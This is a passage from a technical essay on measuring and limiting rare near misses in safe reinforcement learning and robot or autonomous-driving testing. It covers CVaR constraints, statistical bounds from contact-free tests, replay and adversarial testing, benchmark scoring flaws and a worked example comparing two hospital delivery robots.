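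Later methods predict quantiles, the costs below which given shares of outcomes fall, and average the highest ones. This avoids assuming a particular distribution, but the number of quantiles limits what the critic can represent. One of Tetteh and Fleming's critics predicts 16 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest at about the 97th percentile. If a near miss occurs in 2% of episodes and the other episodes have zero cost, even a perfectly accurate critic would predict zero for all 16 quantiles at the start of an episode. The risk may show up in the quantiles later, as the agent approaches the hazard and a near miss becomes more likely.

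A strict limit on bad outcomes can also stop the agent from learning the task. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show this in a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually has a cost of 2, but the cost is 20 if a guard is present. The long route always has a cost of 4. The limit is 5, and α is 0.05.

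If the guard is present 15% of the time, the short route has an average cost of 4.7, which satisfies an expected-cost constraint. Its CVaR is 20, so only the long route satisfies the CVaR limit. As expected, an algorithm that limited the average never settled on the long route. WCSAC found the long route in 60% of training runs, but in only 30% when the guard was present 10% of the time. The failed runs got stuck in poor policies, and McCarthy and colleagues show one such policy that took neither route.

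McCarthy and colleagues' own method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), explores more boldly. It trains several critics and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. While collecting data, it favors actions that might have a high reward or a low cost, given that uncertainty. ORAC found the long route in 100% and 80% of runs. But this boldness is a problem when training on a real robot, and the researchers state that the method does not guarantee safe exploration.

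Two other experiments show the same difficulty. In Kim and Oh's simulation of a wheeled Jackal robot, WCSAC agents stayed at their starting positions. In a simulated task with a four-legged robot, Tetteh and Fleming's version of WCSAC kept the worst episodes within the budget but averaged a return of −683, while their own CVaR method averaged 2,656. Kim and Oh blame WCSAC's unstable Lagrangian penalty. Limiting CVaR does not explain these failures on its own, since Kim and Oh's method also limits CVaR and did move the Jackal.

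In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) compare recent episodes with an acceptable cost distribution, using a statistical measure called the kernelized Stein discrepancy, rather than estimating the tail directly. They divide each episode's cost by the budget and cap the result at 1. The acceptable distribution specifies how many episodes should have zero cost, how many may exceed the budget and how the others should be spread. If the risk estimate from the comparison is low enough, the next update improves the reward. Otherwise, the update only reduces cost.

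On PointGoal1, a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, 98.7% of SteinGate's episodes in the last fifth of training were within the cost budget, compared with 25.8% for CPO, which limits the average cost. The return in those episodes was 9.8 for SteinGate and 19.2 for CPO. A method that fitted the tail using extreme value theory was as safe as SteinGate, but its return was only 3.7.

If the cost counts only contacts, SteinGate, like the other methods, treats an episode without contact as ideal, however close the agent came to one. Because the cost is capped, an episode just over the budget also counts the same as a disastrous one. The method worked with as few as 8 episodes per update, but an event that occurs in 1% of episodes would be missing from 92% of batches that size.

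### How well training controls the worst episodes

Tetteh and Fleming tested how standard algorithms that limit the average behave in their worst episodes. They evaluated five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, though not every algorithm on every task. The budget was 25, and they ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. All five algorithms have results for PointGoal1:

| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
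|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Across the three tasks, the worst 10% of episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. However, only CPO on PointGoal1 met the budget on average, so most of these results do not show a policy meeting the budget on average while far exceeding it in its worst episodes. A second experiment, on a box-pushing task, gives a clearer example. SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 8 across all episodes but 76 across the worst 10%.

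Tetteh and Fleming then tried four ways to tighten the constraint on tasks with many hazards. The first learned which states could still lead to safety and pursued reward only in those states. The second gave the agent its remaining budget and penalized it for exceeding that budget. The third kept an ordinary critic but adjusted the penalty according to the worst recent episodes. The fourth adjusted the penalty in the same way but used a critic that predicts quantiles.

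All four failed in the same way. As the constraint became stricter, the return on PointGoal1 fell toward zero, but CVaR stayed above about 130. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the agent has to go to do the task. Another possible explanation is that the agent nearly stops moving but sometimes ends up inside a hazard region, where it incurs a cost at every step.

The results were much better for simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's main CVaR method, adapted from ORAC, kept the worst 10% within the budget in every training run on three of four tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. But CVaR was not essential, since a version that limited the average instead also succeeded in every run on both tasks where they tested it. SAC-Lagrangian also produced policies with safe tails on two tasks when trained with a budget of 5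 or 10 instead of 25, though with only one training run per setting.

Tetteh and Fleming propose that training can limit the cost of the worst episodes when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Their successful running robots did this in almost every episode. On a button-pressing task, only 7% of episodes stayed within the budget. When they varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, the return stayed near 27 with one, four and eight hazards, while CVaR rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With two hazards, 94% of episodes stayed within the budget, but CVaR was 116 and the return was slightly negative. This comparison used one training run per setting, so it can't establish the cause.

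Other studies suggest that methods can stay within budget on navigation tasks. On a version of PointGoal1 with shorter episodes, ORAC kept the worst quarter of episodes at an average cost of 10.0, equal to its budget. Tetteh and Fleming trained for 1 million steps, compared with 5 million for McCarthy and colleagues and 10 million for Chemingui and colleagues, so the failures may partly reflect short training or other differences in the setup.

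Most of Tetteh and Fleming's main results come from three training runs per method, and each CVaR estimate uses only ten episodes. Their costs also count violations rather than near misses, so a policy that passed close to every hazard region without entering one would have no cost even in its worst episodes.

### CVaR with a cost for being close to obstacles

He and colleagues come closest to testing CVaR on near misses. They trained a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to cross an arena with eight round obstacles. A distance below 0.4 meters counts as a collision and ends the episode. The cost is 1 on every step below 0.5 meters, so the robot can incur a cost without colliding. Their method, VIA, limits the CVaR of the summed cost for the worst 10% of episodes to 10. They compared it with six other methods, which they adapted to the same underlying algorithm:

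| Method | What it limits | Collision rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 15.0% | Not given |
| TD7 | Nothing | 12.0% | Not given |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Average | 36.0% | 3.52 |
| RCPO | Average | 4.0% | 1.17 |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 12.0% | 1.79 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 24.0% | 3.22 |
| VIA | CVaR | 1.7% | 1.52 |

VIA, a CVaR method, had the fewest collisions, but RCPO, which limits only the average, had fewer than the other two CVaR methods. The gap between VIA and RCPO was smaller than the variation between training runs. The choice of algorithm seems to matter at least as much as whether it limits the average or CVaR.

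He and colleagues also varied only the share of worst episodes that VIA limits. The collision rate was 12% when they limited the worst 90% of episodes, 10% for the worst half and 1.7% for the worst 10%. This is better evidence for focusing on bad episodes, but the limit was 10 each time, and the same limit is stricter when it applies to a smaller share of the worst episodes. An equally strict limit on the average might have helped as much.

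The algorithm also does not enforce CVaR exactly as the paper defines it. Its printed rule for adjusting the penalty compares the limit with the average cost plus the cost at the 90th percentile. For policy D, the 90th percentile is 0, so the rule would use 0.045 instead of the true CVaR of 0.45. He and colleagues chose this rule because a critic trained partly on old data was less reliable. A designer who needs a true CVaR limit should calculate CVaR from recent complete episodes and check it separately.

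Like other flat costs, the danger-distance cost is the same at 0.49 meters as at 0.41. Kim and Oh used a graded cost in several tasks:

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(0.2-x)}}$$

where x is the distance to the nearest obstacle in meters. The cost is 0.05 at half a meter, 0.5 at 0.2 meters and 0.88 at zero. They compared two versions of their algorithm, one limiting the worst 12.5% and the other the average. On two navigation tasks with wheeled or point-like robots, the CVaR version had fewer violations in total and a similar score. With a four-legged robot, both had about the same number of violations. The numerical limit was again the same for both versions, which made the CVaR version stricter.

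The CVaR version also made no contact and recorded no violations in ten episodes on a real Jackal robot. This result is encouraging, but even a policy that fails in a quarter of episodes has about a 6% chance of completing ten without a failure. In 500 trials with a real Jackal, He and colleagues found a collision rate of 8%, compared with 1.7% in simulation.

### Few bad episodes and an imperfect simulator

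CVaR uses only a small part of the data. A batch of 30 episodes contains three in the worst 10%, and collecting even ten in the worst 1% takes 1,000 episodes. About one in five batches of 30 would contain none of Policy D's near misses, and in those batches its average cost and CVaR would both be zero. Collecting more episodes helps when evaluating a finished policy. But Chemingui and colleagues point out that the policy keeps changing during training, so older episodes no longer represent its behavior accurately.

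Reusing costly steps more often is a partial remedy. Tetteh and Fleming take a quarter of each critic's training batch from the 10% of stored steps with the highest costs. With a proximity cost, those steps would include the closest approaches. With an indicator cost and no contacts, all stored costs would be zero, so the method would have nothing useful to select. Designers should also check that the critic does not overestimate how often costly steps occur.

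CVaR also depends on the noise in the simulator, because it describes the worst episodes that the simulator produces. Robot A's CVaR on the proximity cost is 0.78 with the simulated error of 2 centimeters and 0.93 with the deployment error of 4. A would therefore meet a limit of 0.8 in simulation but exceed it in deployment. Reducing α does not correct this, since even the worst 1% of simulated passes contain only simulated errors. The designer has to include the larger errors in training or set the limit low enough to allow for them.

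## Judging a policy that has never touched a hazard

When an agent finishes all its tests without a single contact, someone has to decide whether it can work around people. The tester can use the clean record to estimate an upper bound on the contact rate under test conditions. The record does not show how narrowly the agent avoided contact or what would happen if conditions changed slightly, so the tester has to examine both separately.

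### What zero contacts prove

Suppose the agent makes contact with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances in another. The probability of n episodes without contact is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

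A thousand clean episodes are therefore consistent with a contact rate of up to 0.003. The tester needs about 300,000 clean episodes to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If each episode lasts a minute, a real robot would have to run for 208 days without a break. A single contact during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of episodes, and the same claim then requires about 470,000 episodes.

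Test episodes are often less independent than they look. A deterministic policy in a simulator without randomness repeats the same episode whenever it starts from the same position, so a thousand such runs amount to one episode. Similarly, if a tester runs 50 episodes in each of 20 floor plans, and contact depends mainly on the floor plan, the evidence about new buildings comes from 20 cases rather than 1,000. Up to 14% of floor plans could then be dangerous.

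Choosing a policy because of its clean record also invalidates the bound. A policy with a contact rate of 1% has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without contact. If a team trains ten such policies and tests each for 100 episodes, there is a 99% chance that at least one will have a clean record. The team should retest the policy it picks on new episodes.

The bound also assumes that the setting and the policy stay the same. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the taxis had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but 35% fewer in San Francisco. Human drivers also differ between the two cities, but anyone who had only the Phoenix results would have overestimated the reduction in San Francisco.

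Even very long records can't rule out rare events. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. A type of crash that never happened in that distance could still happen once every 90 million miles.

### Reporting the close calls

The tester should record the minimum clearance or the lowest time to collision (TTC) of every episode and report its distribution next to the average cost. It is usually enough to list the median, the 5th and 1st percentiles and the lowest value separately for each type of hazard. The lowest value tends to fall as the number of episodes grows, so it is comparable only between policies tested for the same number of episodes. Like an estimate of CVaR, the 1st percentile depends on few episodes, about ten in a test of a thousand.

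*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) shows why it helps to report time to collision (TTC) alongside an overall driving score. Two of its simulated planners had almost equal scores, 0.72 and 0.70, but their TTCs were 1.44 and 0.71 seconds. The reported TTC ranges overlap, so the difference is uncertain, but readers could not see it from the overall scores alone.

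A different summary measures how long violations last. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that a total cost does not distinguish one long violation from several brief ones. In their example, two agents have similar total costs, but one spends up to 8 steps in a row in a forbidden zone and the other at most 3.

Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) divides the longest unbroken run of costly steps in each episode by the episode's length, then averages the highest result from each batch of training episodes. In 50-step episodes, runs of 8 and 3 costly steps would count as 0.16 and 0.06.

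Eckel and colleagues designed EMCC to compare how safely algorithms explore during training. It counts only steps that have a cost, so with an indicator cost, every policy without contact gets zero. It also ignores severity and repetition, so eight separate one-step collisions with a person give a lower value than one collision that lasts two steps.

Batch size also matters, because the highest of ten values tends to exceed a single value. In the experiments, some algorithms collected at least 10 episodes per update and others only one. A tester can still use the idea by measuring the longest time the agent spends within, say, 5 centimeters of a hazard.

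### Replaying the closest episodes

A small clearance suggests a near miss but does not prove one. In a simulator, the tester can check directly whether a small change would have caused contact.

The tester picks the episodes that came closest to a hazard, for example 50 out of 1,000, and restores the simulator to its state a few seconds before each closest approach. The tester then changes one thing and lets the policy act again rather than repeating the recorded actions, because a real agent would respond to the change. A first replay without any change should reproduce the original episode. If it doesn't, the saved state lacks something, such as the policy's memory or the state of the random number generator.

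| What to change | Example | What a contact would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Start the agent or the hazard 3 cm to one side | Too little clearance for ordinary position errors |
| Timing | Delay every action by 0.1 s, or let a person arrive 0.2 s earlier | Late braking or turning |
| Obstacle size | Add 2 cm to every side | Dependence on exact models of objects |
| Sensor noise | Add the errors measured on the real sensor | Confidence in a single reading |

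Suppose the tester replays each of the 50 episodes with 20 different changes, and 200 of these 1,000 replays end in contact. The 50 episodes made up 5% of the original test, so if changes like these occurred in every episode, the closest episodes alone would produce a contact rate of 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. The tester should also replay some episodes picked at random, because a large clearance doesn't protect against every change, as the earlier example of a robot with delayed commands showed.

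Two driving benchmarks built on recorded human driving have been used for similar tests. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), the second version of NAVSIM has a second stage that tests the policy in prepared follow-up scenes, which represent continuations such as near misses. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) added noise to the positions and sizes of detected road users in nuPlan, based on the errors of an ordinary onboard detector, and one learned planner's score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. A combined score doesn't show whether the car had more near misses or only drove more slowly, so a tester would need the separate results.

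### Testing beyond the training values

A replay uses small changes around a few episodes, whereas in a parameter sweep the tester runs complete tests, increasing one quantity step by step until the policy fails. The range should go well past the training values, as when Hao enlarged the pillars around a robot arm. The most useful result is often the value at which the contact rate crosses the acceptable limit, which the tester can compare with the values likely in deployment.

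Sweeping one quantity at a time can miss combinations. Robot A, which passes a machine at 8 centimeters, shows how large the difference can be:

| Conditions | Contact rate, robot A |
|---|---|
| Position error of 2 cm, as in the simulator | 0.003% |
| Machine 3 cm larger | 0.6% |
| Position error of 4 cm | 2.3% |
| Both changes together | 10.6% |

The combined rate is more than three times the sum of the separate rates. With both changes, Robot B, which has 20 centimeters of clearance, would touch the machine about once in 94,000 passes. Testing every combination of many quantities takes too long, so a practical compromise is to sweep each one separately and then combine the two or three that did the most harm.

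Moving a policy to a new place changes many things at once. *Towards learning-based planning* trained a planner only on data from Las Vegas and tested it with reactive simulated traffic in four cities. The planner scored 0.57 in Las Vegas, and only the tests in other cities revealed the drop, with scores of 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left.

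### Searching for failures

Random tests and sweeps can miss a rare combination of events. A tester can instead train an adversary, a second agent rewarded for making the tested policy fail.

In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) trained an adversary to test Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The adversary earned a reward of 100 for a collision and 1/TTC (the inverse of time to collision) on every other step. This reward is a proximity cost with its sign reversed, and like that cost, it lets the adversary learn from near misses before it has caused a crash.

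In one experiment, the adversary controlled another vehicle, the time of day and the weather. It learned to create dense fog, in which Apollo couldn't read the traffic light and stopped driving. In the other, the adversary controlled only the other vehicle's speed along a fixed path. It let Apollo come up behind the vehicle, then made the vehicle reverse, which caused a collision.

Both results are useful, but neither estimates risk. Drivers rarely reverse into the car behind them, so the tester should limit the adversary to behavior seen in real traffic or judge afterward how plausible each failure is. The fog case caused no contact, so a collision log would have recorded it as safe, but Cho and Behl point out that a sudden stop could cause other vehicles to collide.

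The printed formula for TTC also needs correcting. It divides the distance by the difference between the two vehicles' speeds, without specifying direction. If a program uses speeds without direction, two cars approaching head-on at 10 meters per second each have an infinite TTC, although they are closing at 20 meters per second. The adversary would then receive no reward for a very dangerous situation.

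When an adversary finds no failure, the tester can't apply the 3/n bound to the adversary's attempts, because they are not a random sample of normal episodes. A report should state how long the adversary searched and what it controlled. If the adversary also finds no failure in a policy that the tester knows to be bad, the search was probably too weak.

### Estimating how often rare failures happen

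Importance sampling makes a dangerous situation more common in the simulation, then corrects for this when calculating the contact rate.

Suppose a person steps out in front of a robot in 1 of 1,000 episodes, and the robot hits them in 10% of those cases. The true contact rate is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary episodes would most likely contain no contact. The tester instead makes the person step out in half of the episodes. Of 1,000 episodes, about 500 then include the person and about 50 end in contact. The simulation made this event 500 times as common as it really is, so each contact counts as 1/500:

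$$\text{contact rate} \approx \frac{50 \times 1/500}{1000} = 0.0001$$

In general, each contact gets a weight equal to its probability under normal conditions divided by its probability in the test:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{contacts}} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here x_i is what happened in an episode with contact, p(x_i) is its normal probability, and q(x_i) is the probability the tester gave it. An ordinary simulation would need about 500,000 episodes to produce 50 contacts. Cho and Behl mention earlier work that used an adaptive version of the method to estimate the probability of accidents in simulated driving.

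The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed frequency. If people really step out in 1 of 200 episodes, the contact rate is five times as high. The method is also precise only for the danger that the tester made more common. The 500 episodes in which nobody stepped out contained no contact, but under the 3/n bound, that is consistent with a contact rate of up to 0.6% in such episodes. A single contact among them would get a weight of about 2 and make the estimate about 20 times as high. The tester therefore needs separate tests for each kind of danger and enough ordinary episodes. The tester can also check the estimate by using extreme value theory to fit a curve to the near misses.

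### Real robots and recorded data

Hardware tests are usually too few to estimate a low contact rate accurately. Thirty real runs without contact show only that the contact rate is below about 10%.

Thirty runs are enough, however, to check the simulator's assumptions. If position errors follow a bell curve, 30 runs determine their standard deviation to within about 13%. For robot A, a tester would find errors of about 4 centimeters instead of the simulated 2 and could rerun the simulation with the correct value. The tester can also repeat the most dangerous replays without hurting anyone by using foam copies of the machine or a padded dummy in place of a person.

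Recorded data can supply situations that the designer didn't think of. *Ozone* (2026) combines traffic recordings from several sources and marks the near misses in them using surrogate safety measures. A tester can place a policy in these situations and see what it does. But the other road users in a recording don't react to the policy. If it brakes earlier than the original driver, the recorded car behind may hit it, even though a real driver might have avoided the collision.

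### How driving benchmarks score near misses

The first nuPlan proposal, *NuPlan* (2021), included several graded measures, including time to collision (TTC) and the speed of a passing vehicle relative to its distance. The later score reduces TTC to pass or fail. According to *Sequence of Expert* (2025), the TTC result has a weight of 5, the same as progress along the route. A collision that is the car's fault can reduce the whole score to zero.

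NAVSIM's original score has a similar structure:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress from 0 to 1, and C is 1 for a comfortable ride. The benchmark projects the car's planned path over 4 seconds. The time-to-collision (TTC) term drops from 1 to 0 if TTC falls below a threshold at any step (*NAVSIM*, 2024). *Centaur* (2025) gives the threshold as 1 second.

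The score records near misses, unlike a collision count, but a car with a time to collision of 1.1 seconds gets the same result as one with 10 seconds. A car that has a near miss but does everything else perfectly scores 7/12, or 0.58. If this happens in 5% of scenes, the average falls by only about 2 points out of 100.

The weight of a TTC failure varies between benchmarks. *Latent-WAM* (2026) gives the formulas for NAVSIM's second version and for HUGSIM, another driving simulator:

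| Score | Weight of TTC | What an otherwise perfect car loses |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | 5 of 12 | 0.42 |
| NAVSIM, second version | 5 of 16 | 0.31 |
| HUGSIM, per frame | 5 of 7 | 0.71 |

HUGSIM also counts static objects such as fences when it calculates TTC. According to *MORE* (2026), NAVSIM's second version cancels a penalty, including one for a near miss, if the human driver in the recording failed the same criterion. This is fair where nobody could have kept a safe distance, but it also means the software isn't penalized for repeating a human's bad habit.

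Scene selection in the first version has a similar effect. *NAVSIM* removed every scene in which the human driver's path scored below 0.8, to ensure a good solution existed and to filter out labeling errors. A human near miss can score at most 0.58, so the filter also removed every scene in which the driver failed the TTC test. These may be some of the scenes where near misses are most likely.

Neither benchmark penalizes the car when another vehicle hits it from behind, and nuPlan calculates time to collision mainly for objects ahead and crossing traffic. A car that brakes for no reason and nearly causes a rear-end crash may therefore lose no points for it.

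*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, where simulated traffic reacts to the car. Across eight driving systems, the correlation with the Bench2Drive score was 0.59 for the time-to-collision (TTC) term and 0.83 for progress. The paper also found that a simpler formula without TTC and comfort predicted the score equally well.

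This is weak evidence against measuring TTC. With eight systems, a correlation of 0.59 could be due to chance, and their TTC results all lay between 92.9 and 97.2 out of 100. More importantly, the Bench2Drive score combines route completion with penalties for infractions such as collisions and running red lights. If it doesn't count near misses, there is little reason to expect a measure of near misses to predict it.

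The SafeDrive system had the best safety results in NAVSIM but came fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ranking to penalties for slow driving. But they also state that the protocol behind these scores reports slow driving separately, so their explanation needs checking.

### What developers have published

Waymo's public comparisons with human drivers count crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, divides the crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews this and other comparisons and reports that crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. But none of these results shows how often a taxi came close to a crash.

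The lightest contacts come closest to this. According to Waymo, 45% of the crashes it reported to the US government changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mile per hour, which usually causes only dents or scratches. The figure excludes collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles. Waymo says it can't yet reliably compare its rate of such minor crashes with that of human drivers.

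Outside researchers have trouble calculating even ordinary crash rates. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that US companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles those vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. A developer that wants others to judge its near misses would have to publish the number of close calls, the definition it used and the distance driven.

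### Results that look better than they are

A tester can often make either of two policies look safer by choosing the near-miss threshold after seeing the results, or by choosing then between clearance, time to collision and headway. If a tester compares two equally safe policies on ten independent measures, there is a 40% chance that at least one difference will be statistically significant at the 5% level. Testers should set the measures and thresholds in advance and publish the whole distribution of each measure, so that readers can apply other thresholds.

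Some driving researchers also test a policy with the proxy they trained it on, even though optimizing a proxy can make it a worse measure (Goodhart's law). *HAD* (2026) trained a driving policy on NAVSIM's own score, and the policy scored 97.1 on time-to-collision (TTC), compared with 91.6 when trained on a distance-based reward. *MTDrive* (2026) uses the benchmark's collision and TTC feedback in both training and evaluation. Such results can't show whether the policy became safer at a TTC just above 1 second, because the score no longer changes there.

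*DriveReward* (2026) also trains on a predicted NAVSIM score, but it reports results on Bench2Drive, a better test with different rules and reactive traffic. A test for near misses would also need a measure of closeness that was not used in training.

An agent that stands still can get perfect safety results. *DriveMind* (2025) compared its method with a baseline whose reward was −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It notes that the best strategy under such a reward is often to stay put, and one algorithm learned to drive at almost zero speed. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), a policy trained only on safety rewards scored 98.6 for avoiding collisions but 72.0 overall. Adding a reward for progress raised the overall score to 82.4.

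Under NAVSIM's formula, a car that stays safely stopped for the whole scene can score 7/12, since it loses only the points for progress. A car that makes full progress but has a near miss gets the same score.

Benchmarks deal with this in several ways. According to *Driving is a Game* (2025), a car that covers less than 20% of the human driver's distance fails nuPlan's progress test and scores zero overall. *nuPlan-R* (2025) also reports the share of scenes in which every core measure exceeds 0.5, so that a high value on one can't make up for a failure on another. Ferrag and colleagues give episodes separate labels for reaching the goal safely, stopping safely and driving inefficiently.

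Too much caution can also be dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026. The Waymos' mistakes were almost always ones of excessive caution, as when a car stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. A tester should therefore also record near misses between other road users, and how the agent affected them.

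### A report on two policies

Suppose a hospital must choose between policies E and F for a robot that will deliver supplies along its corridors. The hospital will accept one contact with furniture in 1,000 deliveries, but only one contact with a person in 20,000. It also sets limits for the other measures before the tests. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Limit | Policy E | Policy F |
|---|---|---|---|
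| Contacts in 3,000 normal episodes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliveries completed | At least 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Average delivery time | At most 80 s | 62 s | 71 s |
| Median of the minimum clearance | None | 12 cm | 30 cm |
| 1st percentile of the minimum clearance | None | 5 cm | 18 cm |
| Episodes with a clearance below 5 cm | At most 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Contacts in 1,000 replays of the 50 closest episodes | At most 50 | 212 | 3 |
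| Contacts per 1,000 episodes, obstacles 5 cm larger | At most 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Contacts per 1,000 episodes, obstacles 10 cm larger | None | 252 | 0 |
| Estimated contacts with people who step out | At most 1 in 20,000 deliveries | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Contacts in 30 real runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real clearance, average and standard deviation | None | 11 cm, 4.5 cm | 29 cm, 6 cm |

Both policies have an average contact cost of zero, and 3,000 episodes without contact put the upper bound on their contact rates at 1 in 1,000. Someone who saw only the first three rows would choose E, which is faster and completes more deliveries.

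E fails the limits on close passes, replays and larger obstacles. The real runs also suggest that it is unsafe. If the real clearances follow a bell curve, an average of 11 centimeters with a standard deviation of 4.5 implies about 7 contacts per 1,000 deliveries. At that rate, thirty runs would still have an 80% chance of producing no contacts. The hospital should reject E, although retraining it with a proximity cost might solve the problem.

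F passes these tests easily but fails the one for people who step out from behind parked beds. The hospital estimates from corridor video that this happens once in 2,000 deliveries, so the 3,000 normal episodes would contain only one or two such cases. The tester simulated 1,000 more episodes in which someone always stepped out. F hit the person in 120 of them and E in 180. Dividing these shares by 2,000 gives the rates in the table.

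The estimate for F depends more on the video than on the simulation. If people step out once in 3,000 deliveries, F's rate is 1 in 25,000, which is within the limit. If they step out once in 1,000, the rate is about 1 in 8,000. The hospital could record more video, but a lower speed limit beside parked beds would probably reduce the danger however often people step out. The tester would then have to repeat the whole series, including the 3,000 normal episodes, because slowing down changes when and where the robot meets other people.
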